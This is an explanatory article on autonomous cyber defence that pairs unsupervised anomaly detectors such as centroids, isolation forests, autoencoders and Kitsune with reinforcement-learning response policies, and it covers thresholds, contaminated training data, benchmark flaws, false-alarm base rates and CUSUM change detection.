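# Combining unsupervised anomaly detection with learned response policies in autonomous cyber defence

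## What anomaly detection and automated response each do in defending a network

Autonomous cyber defence uses software to watch a computer network for intruders and act against them without waiting for a person to give the order. The software detects intrusions by looking for signs of them in the network's traffic, log files and running programs, and responds with actions such as cutting an infected machine off from the others or wiping it and reinstalling clean software. Researchers have worked on automating detection since the 1980s. Automated response has mostly relied on rules that engineers write in advance, and work on software that learns which response to choose dates largely from the 2020s.

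### An intrusion in a small company

A hypothetical firm has forty staff laptops, a file server, a server that checks passwords and a backup server. Security people call each of these machines a host. An attacker phones an employee in accounts, poses as the IT help desk and persuades her to install a remote-support tool. This gives him a foothold on one host, with her access rights. Voice phishing of this kind began 11% of the intrusions covered in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a yearly summary of the break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigates. Only the exploitation of software flaws was more common, at 32%. A defender could notice a program that has never run on that laptop before, or a connection to an unfamiliar address. It could then end the session, lock the account or isolate the laptop, which would leave one employee unable to work for an afternoon.

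Next the attacker moves from the laptop to other machines. The laptop starts contacting hosts it has never contacted before, logins fail on the file server, and eventually the attacker logs in to the password server with an administrator's password. The attacker may do all this with administration tools the firm installed, a technique called living off the land, so there may be no malicious file to find. A defender can still block traffic between the laptop and the servers, or reset passwords. But the list of suspect hosts is growing, and isolating the password server stops work for everybody.

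The attacker then copies out the customer database, or encrypts the firm's files and demands payment. Either is fairly easy to detect, because outbound traffic jumps or thousands of files change at once, but detection at this stage comes late. Closing the connection saves only the data that has not yet left, and restoring the encrypted hosts depends on the backups, which ransomware groups systematically targeted in 2025, according to Kutscher.

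The speed of intrusions varies widely. Mandiant's median "dwell time", the period an intruder spends in a network before being discovered, was 14 days in 2025, and 122 days for espionage. Some criminals break in and then pass their access to a second group. Their median time to hand over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The 22-second figure somewhat overstates the speed of the whole attack, since the second group still has to spread through the network and do its damage. Still, nobody in a security team can read and judge an alert in 22 seconds, and this is the main practical reason to automate response as well as detection.

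### Signatures and anomalies

Signature detection, one of the two main ways to notice an attacker, compares each event with a list of patterns from known attacks. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe". The method is simple and very effective against known attacks, but a signature for "freepics.exe" no longer matches if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe".

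Anomaly detection software spends days or weeks building a profile of how a user, host or network normally behaves, then flags significant departures from it. In Scarfone and Mell's example, web browsing normally takes up 13% of a firm's internet traffic in working hours, and a much larger share triggers an alert. Many detectors compute an anomaly score, which measures how unusual an event is, and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold.

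Someone has to see an attack and describe it before a signature for it can exist. A profile needs only records of the network's own ordinary life. New malware that makes a laptop send hundreds of emails an hour will therefore stand out against the laptop's profile even if no one has ever come across that malware. This matters more than it used to: by Kutscher's estimate, attackers in 2025 exploited software flaws on average seven days *before* the vendor released a fix, when defenders will often have no signature either. (A related method, stateful protocol analysis, checks traffic against a vendor's model of how a protocol such as file transfer should run. It can catch some novel attacks too, but only those that break the protocol's rules.)

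In practice, this works only if the attack looks unusual in whatever the detector measures. An intruder who uses the accountant's password during office hours to open files she normally opens may not look unusual. Many harmless events also look unusual enough to raise an alert. Scarfone and Mell describe a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run while the software was building its profile, it will probably set off an alert the first time it runs. An anomaly score measures rarity, so a score of 0.97 does not mean a 97% chance of attack.

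### From an alert to a response

Even a correct alert leaves open how to respond, and an attack can do a great deal of damage even when it is diagnosed quickly. On the eve of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia released HermeticWiper, malware that deletes the software a computer needs to start. Engineers analysed it and supplied signatures within hours. But the malware was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later, according to a 2023 report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute. The attackers had been inside the networks before anyone detected the malware.

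Acting immediately can also be a mistake. In 2020 the cyber security authorities of five countries published joint advice on errors organisations make when responding to an intruder. One is fixing the affected systems too early, so that the intruder notices and changes tactics. Another is pre-emptively blocking the attacker's servers, which can prevent defenders from seeing what the attacker is doing, according to CISA (2020), the US agency in the group. TechTarget quoted the officials as warning that intruders who know they have been seen may hide their tracks or set off ransomware. ACSC (2020), the Australian agency, summarised the recommended approach as collecting evidence first, then acting without alerting the intruder.

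Six years later, Kutscher gave the opposite advice, that security teams should treat even routine malware alerts as urgent and clean up before a human attacker starts typing. The right advice seems to depend on the intruder. Patience suits a case where a spy has been reading email for four months, but it is disastrous against a ransomware crew. A defender cannot tell from an anomaly score which of the two it is facing.

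The usual way to automate the choice is a playbook, a predefined list of actions for a given kind of event, such as isolating a host that shows signs of malware and revoking its user's credentials. Companies run playbooks on SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms. Playbooks are fast, and an auditor can read them, but they work less well the further an event is from the case their writers had in mind. ACSC's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that a badly configured platform may mistake regular user behaviour for an incident, isolate it and disrupt services, and it advises organisations without an experienced security team against buying one. Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023) go further in *Automated Cyber Defence*, saying that modern attacks easily get past such hard-coded automation. They also distinguish single-step response, which picks whatever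 looks best for the next moment, from sequential response, which takes into account where each action leads. A playbook can contain several steps, but its writers have to plan the sequences in advance, and even a small network has a huge number of possible sequences.

### Reinforcement learning in plain terms

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software to make sequences of decisions by letting it try things and scoring the results. Its basic vocabulary carries over to the company network like this:

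| Term | General meaning | In the company network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | The true condition of the environment | Which hosts the attacker controls, which passwords he holds |
| Observation | The part of the state that the learner can see | Alerts and anomaly scores for each host |
| Action | A choice open to the learner at each step | Wait, isolate a host, restore a host |
| Reward | A number that the learner receives after each action | A penalty for each compromised host and for each disruptive response |
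| Policy | The rule that turns what the learner sees into an action | "Two alerts from the file server: isolate it" |

The standard mathematical form is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, write it as (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states, A the set of actions and R the set of possible rewards. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the network moves to state s′ if it is in state s and the defender takes action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

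Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

where rₜ₊₁ is the reward one step from now. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next, so that the past adds nothing.

Looking further ahead can justify restoring a host on weaker suspicion. Hicks and colleagues give typical rewards of −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for taking no action. Suppose that the −2 applies at every step for which the host stays compromised, that restoring works immediately and permanently, and that γ is 1. Let p be the probability that the file server is compromised. Over one step, waiting earns 0.1 − 2p on average and restoring earns −1, so restoring is better only if p is above 0.55. Over ten steps, waiting throughout earns 1 − 20p on average, while restoring now and then leaving the server alone earns −0.1, so restoring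 is better if p is above 0.055. If p is 10%, a defender looking one step ahead should therefore wait, while one looking ten steps ahead should take the server down to restore it. These thresholds also depend heavily on the reward values. A firm that loses a day's sales whenever the file server goes down should set the restoring penalty, which represents the availability cost (the harm that a response does to legitimate work), far higher than 1.

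The defender never sees the state directly, though. It sees only alerts, some of which are false, and a compromised host may raise none. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, extends the MDP to this situation by adding a set of possible observations Ω and an observation model O(o | s, a), the probability of seeing observation o in state s after action a. Past observations now matter, because an alert from a laptop should be interpreted differently after a quiet week than when three neighbouring laptops have just raised alerts. A good policy therefore needs some memory, and the neatest form is a belief, the defender's current probability that a host or network is compromised, given everything it has observed so far. The p in the calculation was a belief. In a POMDP, waiting can also be useful because the next few alerts may show whether there is a compromise, a benefit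 that the calculation left out.

Trial and error on a live company network would mean real outages and real losses, so the learner normally trains in a simulator.

### From Denning's model to learned responses

The idea of joining detection to response dates back to at least 1987, when Dorothy Denning, then at the research institute SRI International, published "An Intrusion-Detection Model". She hypothesized that breaking into a system involves using it abnormally, so a program could find intrusions by comparing the system's activity records with statistical profiles of its users. Her model included rules for responding to anomalies, but they mostly updated profiles and produced reports for a human security officer.

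Ten years later, SRI's *EMERALD* design (Porras and Neumann, 1997) included automated response. Each monitor on the network has an anomaly profiler and a signature engine, which both report to a "resolver". Each of the resolver's countermeasures has conditions for its use, based on the profiler's scores and the severity of any known attack that the signature engine has matched. The resolver can close connections and terminate processes or, more cautiously, check whether the system is still intact. This is recognisably the modern arrangement, with the large difference that only the profiler learned, while people wrote the countermeasures and conditions in advance.

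Automated response lagged behind detection for a long time. CSET found in 2023 that researchers had largely neglected autonomous action compared with autonomous detection, and that no one had put an autonomous cyber defence system into operation. By then reinforcement learning had beaten expert humans at Go, and researchers were building simulated networks to train defenders with the same methods. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, still found no such agents in practical use. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested learned policies on a network of virtual machines with an automated attacker and simulated users. The learned policies defended the network more efficiently overall than a hand-written policy and came closest to the performance of human operators.

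### Two layers that learn, and three risks

Oesch and colleagues also made a good argument for keeping detection and response separate. In a widely used simulator, the learner in effect worked from raw activity data, so it spent its training learning to do what existing detection tools do. The researchers proposed giving it alerts from those tools instead.

A defender that uses an anomaly detector has two layers, the detector and a response policy. The detector scores activity by how far it departs from learned normal behaviour, and needs no labelled attacks. The policy uses those scores, along with whatever else the defender observes, to choose whether to wait, isolate a host or restore it. In principle, the detector can pick up attacks that nobody has described, and the policy can weigh the downsides and timing of a response, which an anomaly score doesn't capture.

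Both layers become less accurate over time if they stop learning. Firms buy new software and hire people, so a fixed profile of normal behaviour slowly goes out of date, which is called concept drift. Attackers also change. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) starts from the problem that a policy trained against a fixed set of attacker actions has to adapt when attackers acquire new ones. The obvious remedy is online adaptation, updating the detector or the policy from live data while the system is running, but this brings three risks.

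The first is instability. Every time the policy isolates a host, it changes the traffic from which the detector learns what is normal, and every change in the detector changes the policy's input. Porras and Neumann anticipated a version of this problem in 1997. Their monitors could reconfigure one another while running, which could have led to endless cycles of changes, so they allowed each monitor to accept reconfiguration requests only from its immediate parent in the hierarchy.

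An attacker can also manipulate a defender that learns from live data, because the attacker produces some of that data and can choose it to mislead the defender's training (poisoning).

The third risk, harmful responses, can occur without an attacker. If the monthly maintenance job triggers an alert and the policy responds by isolating the file server, the firm's own defence causes an outage. A policy that keeps learning may start doing this months after passing its last test.

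## Learning normal behaviour without labelled attacks

An unsupervised detector learns from records that nobody has labelled as attacks or harmless events. Most such detectors rely on nearly all the records being harmless, which is often not the case.

### From raw records to an alert

A network flow record summarises one exchange between the accountant's laptop and another machine. It gives the two addresses, the duration, and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction. A login record gives the account, the machine, the time and whether the login succeeded. A process record lists a running program, the program that started it and the files it accessed.

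Software turns these records into numbers called features, such as how many internal hosts the laptop contacted in an hour and how many logins failed. It usually rescales them, since a feature measured in bytes would otherwise outweigh one that rarely exceeds ten. The detector condenses many hours of features into a profile, then scores each new hour against that profile and compares the score with the threshold.

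Every step in detection loses information. A flow record leaves out the content of packets, so the transfer of a stolen customer database can look like that of a large holiday video. Features tend to drop identity and order, so a count of six hosts in an hour is the same whether they are printers or servers. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (Kamiguchi and Nishio, 2026) deleted addresses and timestamps before training, which stops a detector from memorising particular machines but also hides where the traffic went. The profile of normal behaviour captures rare but legitimate events poorly, such as a monthly maintenance job. The score combines all the features into one number, so a burst of failed logins and a huge upload can both score 0.8. The threshold discards the margin, so an hour that scores just above it produces the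 same alert as one that scores far above it.

### Distance from a centroid

The simplest profile is an average. Centroid detection, which Kloft and Laskov analyse in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), takes the mean of the n training points,

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and scores a new point x by its straight-line distance from that mean:

f(x) = ‖x − c‖

Suppose the detector has seen four quiet hours on the laptop, each recorded as (hosts contacted, failed logins): (2, 1), (4, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 2). The centroid is (3, 1), and each of the four hours is at distance 1 from it. Let the threshold be 2. In the next hour, an intruder starts exploring, and the laptop contacts six hosts and fails five logins. The score is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is above the threshold, so the detector raises an alert.

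The profile is easy to update. If the detector keeps a fixed number n of points and replaces an old point xᵢ with a new point x, the centroid moves from c to c + (x − xᵢ)/n. Replacing (2, 1) with (6, 1) in the example moves it from (3, 1) to (4, 1). An attacker who can generate traffic can exploit this update to move the centroid towards the attack traffic.

A single average describes some machines badly. If a server sends 10 megabytes an hour by day and 90 during its nightly backup, its mean might be 50, and an hour of 50 would get an anomaly score of zero even though the server has never sent that amount in an hour. Kloft and Laskov point out that a mathematical transformation of the data, called a kernel, lets the method represent much more complicated shapes than a ball.

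### Isolation forest

An isolation forest avoids distances altogether. It relies on the fact that a few random cuts are usually enough to separate an odd point from the rest. The construction, as given in *RIFT* (2026), is short:

1. Draw a small random sample of the training data.
2. Pick a feature at random, then pick a cutting value at random between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the sample.
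3. Split the sample at that value, and repeat the procedure on each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.
4. Build many such trees from different samples.

The path length h(x) is the number of cuts between the top of a tree and the place where x ends up. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, a survey with one of the method's inventors among its authors, give the score as

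s(x, n) = 2^(−E(h(x)) / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

E(h(x)) is the average path length over all trees, n is the sample size, and H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. The quantity c(n) is the average path length expected in a tree of n points. A point of average depth therefore scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the point becomes easier to isolate.

For example, a sample of five hours might have the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 20 for a single feature, hosts contacted per hour. The first cut falls between 2 and 20, and it has a 15 in 18 chance of falling between 5 and 20, which isolates the 20 immediately. Isolating the 3 always takes at least two cuts, one on each side. Averaged over all possible trees, isolating the 20 takes 1.18 cuts and isolating the 3 takes 3.38. Since c(5) is 2.57, the score is 0.73 for the 20 and 0.40 for the 3.

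Real forests are larger (commonly 100 trees with 256 points each) but still train in seconds. Their main weakness is that each cut uses only one feature. Cao and colleagues note that this can hide anomalies that line up with a cluster of normal data along one axis, and several later versions cut at an angle instead.

### Autoencoders and Kitsune

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The squeeze prevents it from simply copying, so it has to learn regularities in the training data, and it reproduces badly any input that breaks them. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the root mean squared error over the n features:

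RMSE(x, y) = √( ((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²) / n )

where y is the network's reconstruction of x.

A laptop's uploads and downloads, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, might normally rise and fall together. An autoencoder whose middle layer holds only one number might learn to store their average and output it twice. It would then reconstruct a normal hour of (0.4, 0.5) as (0.45, 0.45), an error of 0.05 in each value. An hour of heavy uploading with almost no downloading, (0.9, 0.1), would come back as (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.4 in each value. Uploads of 0.9 and downloads of 0.1 may each be common, but the error is large because the network has learned that they do not occur together.

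*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a detector small enough for a cheap router. For every packet, Kitsune computes 23 statistics on the recent traffic of the sender and of the sender–receiver pair, such as packet sizes and the gaps between packets. It computes these over five time windows, from a tenth of a second to a minute, giving 115 features. It groups features that tend to vary together, gives each group its own small autoencoder, and feeds all their errors into a final autoencoder, whose own error is the anomaly score. Because the final autoencoder has learned which errors normally rise together, a break in that pattern can raise the score even when no single error is large. On a Raspberry Pi, 35 small autoencoders handled about 5,400 packets a second, compared with about 1,000 for a single large one.

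Kitsune is an "online" detector in that it learns from each packet once and then discards it, so it never needs to store a dataset. But it stops learning after a set training period, which covered between 8 and 52 minutes of traffic in the researchers' tests. That may be enough for a network of surveillance cameras, which do much the same thing all day. Office traffic varies more, and a profile built from eight minutes would miss normal changes such as a lunchtime lull or an overnight backup.

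### Order and cause

An intruder who logs in, lists the folders on the file server, compresses one and uploads it may take no step that is unusual on its own. Sequence models can flag such activity if the steps occur in an unusual order. One common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, carries information from one step to the next. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained an LSTM autoencoder to reconstruct 30 consecutive readings at a time, so that a reading could stand out because of what came before it. The alert applies to the whole window, so someone still has to work out which of the 30 readings caused it.

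An intruder can also evade a fixed-length window by waiting until earlier steps fall outside it. A provenance graph avoids this problem by linking events through cause instead of time. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) defines provenance as data describing how a digital object came to be in its current state. In the graph, programs, files and network connections are nodes, and an edge records that one of them started, read or wrote another. Suppose a mail program saves an attachment, a word processor opens it and starts a command shell, and three weeks later that shell reads the customer database and connects to an outside address. The graph connects these steps in one short path, even though thousands of unrelated events happened between them.

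According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), early systems searched such graphs with hand-written rules or simple statistics, and research then moved to graph neural networks. These networks summarise a node and its neighbours as a list of numbers, which a detector can score like any other features. The volume of data makes this difficult, because a busy host adds edges constantly and the detector has to analyse the graph while it grows.

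### Setting the threshold

All these detectors produce a score, and the operator has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The usual method needs no labelled attacks. The operator runs the detector on a long stretch of apparently quiet data and sets the threshold at a high quantile of the scores. With 10,000 harmless hours, only ten score above the 99.9% quantile, so using it as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, provided that future hours resemble past ones. This controls the false-alarm rate but doesn't show how many attacks will score above the threshold.

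High quantiles also need a lot of data. With 500 hours instead of 10,000, the 99.9% quantile is roughly the highest score. Mirsky and colleagues describe setting the threshold at the highest training score as the naive option. One freak event can then push the threshold above the scores of most attacks. They also suggest fitting a probability distribution to the scores and raising an alert when a score is very improbable under it.

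A cruder rule uses the quartiles Q1 and Q3, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of past observations fall. Any observation more than 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) below Q1 or above Q3 counts as anomalous. For a device whose quartiles are 100 and 140 packets per ten seconds, the limits are 40 and 200. The lower limit is useful because a device that suddenly goes quiet may also have a problem.

A false-alarm rate also means little unless the reader knows what is being counted. Mirsky and colleagues reported results at a rate of 0.001 per packet. One of their cameras sent 290 packets a second, so at that rate it would trigger a false alarm every three or four seconds.

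### When the training data already contains attacks

Kitsune treats all traffic during its training period as harmless, so an intruder already in the network could escape detection, as Mirsky and colleagues warned. This is a serious problem for a firm that installs a detector because it suspects a break-in.

In the centroid example, suppose one training hour in ten is an attack hour at (6, 5). The centroid moves only from (3, 1) to (3.3, 1.4), and the attack's distance from it falls from 5 to 4.5, still far greater than that of any normal hour. But if the operator sets the threshold at the 99% quantile of the training scores, the attack hours raise it to 4.5, and the detector misses the same attack because its score no longer exceeds the threshold.

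Ozbek and colleagues measured the damage to the profile alone. They trained eleven detectors on sensor readings from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, and slipped attack readings into the training data, up to 10% of its original size. They set each threshold on clean data with labelled attacks. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of alerts that are real attacks (precision) with the share of attacks that raise an alert (recall), and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Seven of the detectors did as follows:

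| Detector | What it scores | F1, clean training | Largest fall in F1 | Training time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.442 | 140 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with the 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 37 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 | 117 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 | 264 |
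| PCA | Error after a linear compression | 0.813 | 0.045 | 1.5 |
| Histograms | Rarity of each feature's value, taken separately | 0.771 | 0.007 | 4 |
| Isolation forest | Path length in random trees | 0.733 | 0.000 | 5 |

When random attack readings made up 1% of the training data, the LSTM autoencoder's score fell from 0.881 to 0.440 and the local outlier factor's fell from 0.876 to 0.398. The plain autoencoder's score fell more slowly, to 0.566 when attack readings made up 10%. The isolation forest's score did not fall, but it started low, and the model missed 42% of attack readings even when trained on clean data.

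The pattern makes sense because a few attack readings in the training data can give a detector that compares nearest neighbours a close match for the next attack, but they have little effect on a detector that summarises the whole dataset. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, though. For all the detectors except the LSTM, the researchers split the readings at random, so an attack reading in the training data can come from almost the same moment as one in the test data. The attack readings they added to the LSTM's training data may include some from its test period. A real intruder's next attack would usually match the previous one less closely than these readings match each other.

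On network traffic, the damage from attacks in the training data varied widely between datasets. Kamiguchi and Nishio used Deep SVDD, a relative of centroid detection in which a neural network first maps normal data into a tight ball. When attacks made up 10% of the training flows, F1 fell from 0.973 to 0.925 on the ToN_IoT dataset and from 0.876 to 0.590 on IDS2018. These are best cases, because the researchers reported each detector's highest test score at any point during training, and an operator without labels would not know when to stop.

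Their remedy was to train at 100 separate gateways and leave out the group whose models differed most from the shared one, which brought F1 on IDS2018 back to 0.823. The remedy depends on most gateways being clean, which is plausible for household devices across a country but less so for one small office after an intruder has the administrator's password.

Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, clean the data before training a detector. They run an autoencoder for ten rounds and discard records whose reconstruction improves erratically from round to round. Cleaning improved F1 by an average of 11.2% across eight detectors and ten datasets. However, the method works poorly when attacks are very common in the data, and it discards up to a tenth of the normal records even when there are no attacks. The discarded normal records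 are presumably the unusual ones. If they include records of a monthly maintenance job, the detector is more likely to raise a false alarm the next time the job runs.

### Simple and deep detectors

With clean training data, Ozbek and colleagues' best neural network scored only 0.005 higher than the local outlier factor, a method from 2000. They had tried 216 configurations of that network and 426 of the plain autoencoder, but left most of the simpler detectors at or near their default settings. PCA scored about 0.07 lower than the LSTM autoencoder, but it trained in 1.5 seconds on ordinary processors and its score fell very little when the data was contaminated. They concluded that PCA and a one-class support vector machine, which is also fairly simple, offered the best overall balance. The exact ranking shouldn't be given much weight, because the results come from one dataset from one water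 plant and the LSTM faced a somewhat different test from the others.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) found that the simpler quartile rule outperformed Kitsune on one of Kitsune's own test recordings, in which the Mirai malware infects a small network of household devices. The quartile rule used a single feature, the number of packets in ten seconds. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001, it caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%.

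Counting packets may still be a poor way to catch intruders. An attack that floods a small network is easy to spot, but an intruder quietly reading files might not change the packet count at all. Without a simple baseline, though, researchers cannot tell whether a detector scored highly because it is good or because the test was easy. A firm choosing a detector today would do well to start with an isolation forest or PCA, and to ask for evidence that a larger model works better on its own traffic.

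### Faults in the benchmarks

The Mirai recording runs for 119 minutes, and all harmless activity appears to stop at minute 74, when the attack begins, even though the network has many devices. It may be two recordings joined together, in which case a detector could score well by detecting the join rather than the attack.

CICIDS2017, five days of artificial office traffic with staged attacks, is one of the most widely used benchmarks in the field. Gints Engelen, Vera Rimmer and Wouter Joosen re-examined it in 2021 and found errors in how its makers had generated the traffic, grouped packets into flows, computed features and assigned labels. They rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the data to correct these errors. Such errors can lower a detector's published score, because a wrong label makes a correct result count as a mistake, or raise it, because a detector can score well by recognising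 an artefact that occurs only in the attack traffic. It is therefore hard to tell which of two detectors is better when their scores on the original CICIDS2017 differ by one or two points.

Newer datasets don't necessarily solve this. The part of ToN_IoT that Kamiguchi and Nishio used has about 50,000 normal flows and 161,000 attack flows, so about three quarters of it is attack traffic. High precision, and therefore high F1, is far easier to achieve on such a mixture than on a company network, where attacks are very rare. Their third dataset, NF-UQ-NIDS, combines four older ones, including ToN_IoT and IDS2018, so good results on all three datasets are not independent of each other.

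Another problem is that some researchers use labels to tune their detectors. Ozbek and colleagues chose thresholds using labelled attacks, Masakuna and colleagues set theirs on part of the test data, and Kamiguchi and Nishio used test scores to choose the best point in training. All three teams disclose this, and it is a reasonable way to compare detectors. But a firm with no labelled attacks cannot do any of these things and should expect lower scores.

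### Unusual but harmless

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why machine-learning detectors did well in research but were rarely used on real networks. They argued that machine learning is best at recognising more of what it has already seen, while anomaly detection requires it to find what it hasn't seen. Normal network traffic is also so varied that harmless oddities turn up all the time. A detector can flag an event as unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack, and nothing in the training data connects the two. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Each false alarm also takes up an analyst's time. Their advice included keeping a detector's task narrow.

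Later results mostly support them. Fifteen years on, despite far more powerful models and much richer data, *Cutting the Fuse* still names high false-positive rates and alerts that analysts cannot act on as critical bottlenecks for provenance-graph detectors. Some recent systems try to close the semantic gap by reconstructing the attack around an alert, so that an analyst sees a chain of events instead of a bare score. Detectors can also miss attacks, because malicious events need not be unusual. In the water-plant study, the LSTM autoencoder missed about 20% of attack windows after training on clean data, even though labelled attacks had helped to set its threshold.

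Anomaly detection works best in the kind of narrow setting that Sommer and Paxson recommended. Cameras and water pumps behave repetitively, so a departure from routine is more likely to mean that something is wrong. Activity in an office varies with new staff, software updates and people working at midnight before a deadline, so Sommer and Paxson's objection applies there almost in full.

Training on labelled attacks does not avoid the problem. In *SOUL*, Amalapuram, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on two fully labelled days of CICIDS2017 and tested it on the other three. Its score for detecting attacks, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.985 on the training days to 0.506 on the others. On the larger 2018 version of the dataset, it fell from 0.999 to 0.157. Part of the drop may reflect differences in the proportion of attack traffic from day to day, which affect this score,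 and the labels have a history of errors. Even so, a classifier trained on earlier attacks seems unreliable at detecting later ones.

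## Detecting an intrusion early without too many false alarms

Malicious events are so rare on most networks that even an accurate detector raises far more false alerts than true ones. Raising the alert threshold removes some false alerts but gives an intruder more time before anyone notices. Detectors can improve this trade-off by adding up weak evidence over several minutes instead of judging each event alone.

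### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the forty-laptop firm records a million events a day, ten of them malicious. Its detector catches 90% of malicious events and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would look excellent on a benchmark. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The probability that an alert is true follows from Bayes' theorem, with I standing for an intrusive event and A for an alert:

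P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)]

Here, 9 of the 1,009 alarms, or 0.9%, come from malicious events. Catching all ten malicious events would raise this share only to 1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 8%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a site with a few dozen workstations and a million log records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be true. The paper also notes that nobody had run experiments on how false alarms affect operators in computer security, but research on power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm when half of its warnings are false.

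False alerts still dominate in at least some areas. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 94.1% of the AI-related alerts that reached security teams between February and June 2026 were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. The number of these alerts rose by 685% over the same months. AI-related alerts are a narrow and new category, so they may be noisier than most.

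An analyst can dismiss a false alert in a minute or two without the laptop's owner noticing, but the owner will notice if every alert triggers an automatic response. The firm has 43 hosts, so 1,000 false alerts a day is about 23 per host. If each alert isolated a host for ten minutes, every host would be offline for almost four hours a day. A defender that acts on single alerts therefore needs a far lower false-alarm rate than one that only informs an analyst. Ignoring the alerts is no solution either. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes both points and proposes, as a middle course, a "waiting-time" policy, under which a firm doesn't act on every signal immediately.

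Axelsson conceded that his calculation may not apply fully to anomaly detection. He assumed that each intrusion affects a single group of ten records, but someone using a stolen account may behave oddly for hours. In the firm's case, one alert multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 900 (0.9 divided by 0.001), from about 1 in 100,000 to 9 in 1,000. A second alert about the same activity would multiply them by 900 again, to about 8 to 1, if the detector's errors were independent. The errors are often related, however, because a maintenance job that sets off one false alert may well set off many more.

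### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a standard way to add up evidence when nobody knows in advance when an attack will start. It keeps a running sum, starting at zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), where ℓₜ = log( f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ) )

Here xₜ is the observation at step t, f₀(xₜ) is its probability in normal operation and f₁(xₜ) is its probability during an attack. The log-likelihood ratio ℓₜ is positive when the observation is more probable during an attack than in normal operation. The detector raises an alert when the sum reaches a threshold b.

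For example, a detector might check at each 30-second step whether any login has failed on the firm's password server. Suppose this happens in 10% of steps normally and in 50% when an attacker is guessing passwords. A step with a failed login then adds log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 to the sum, and a step without one subtracts 0.59. In normal operation the sum loses 0.37 per step on average, but the rule stops it from falling below zero, so it stays near zero. During the attack it gains 0.51 per step on average. Without the floor at zero, a quiet month would make the sum so negative that an attack would have to continue for much longer before it triggered an alert.

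The average gain during an attack is the information gained per step, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural ones. It determines the detection delay, approximately:

detection delay ≈ log γ / D

where γ is the mean number of steps between false alarms. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives the matching threshold: setting b to log γ guarantees an average of at least γ steps between false alarms. If the firm accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, or about 3.5 days, the threshold is 9.2. At 0.5 nats per step, the delay is about 18 steps, or 9 minutes.

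No other method can detect a change much sooner than CUSUM under the same assumptions and false-alarm limit. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the proofs that CUSUM minimises the worst-case average delay for a given false-alarm limit, exactly in a slightly modified form and approximately in its usual one. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives log γ / D as a lower bound on any method's delay when false alarms are rare.

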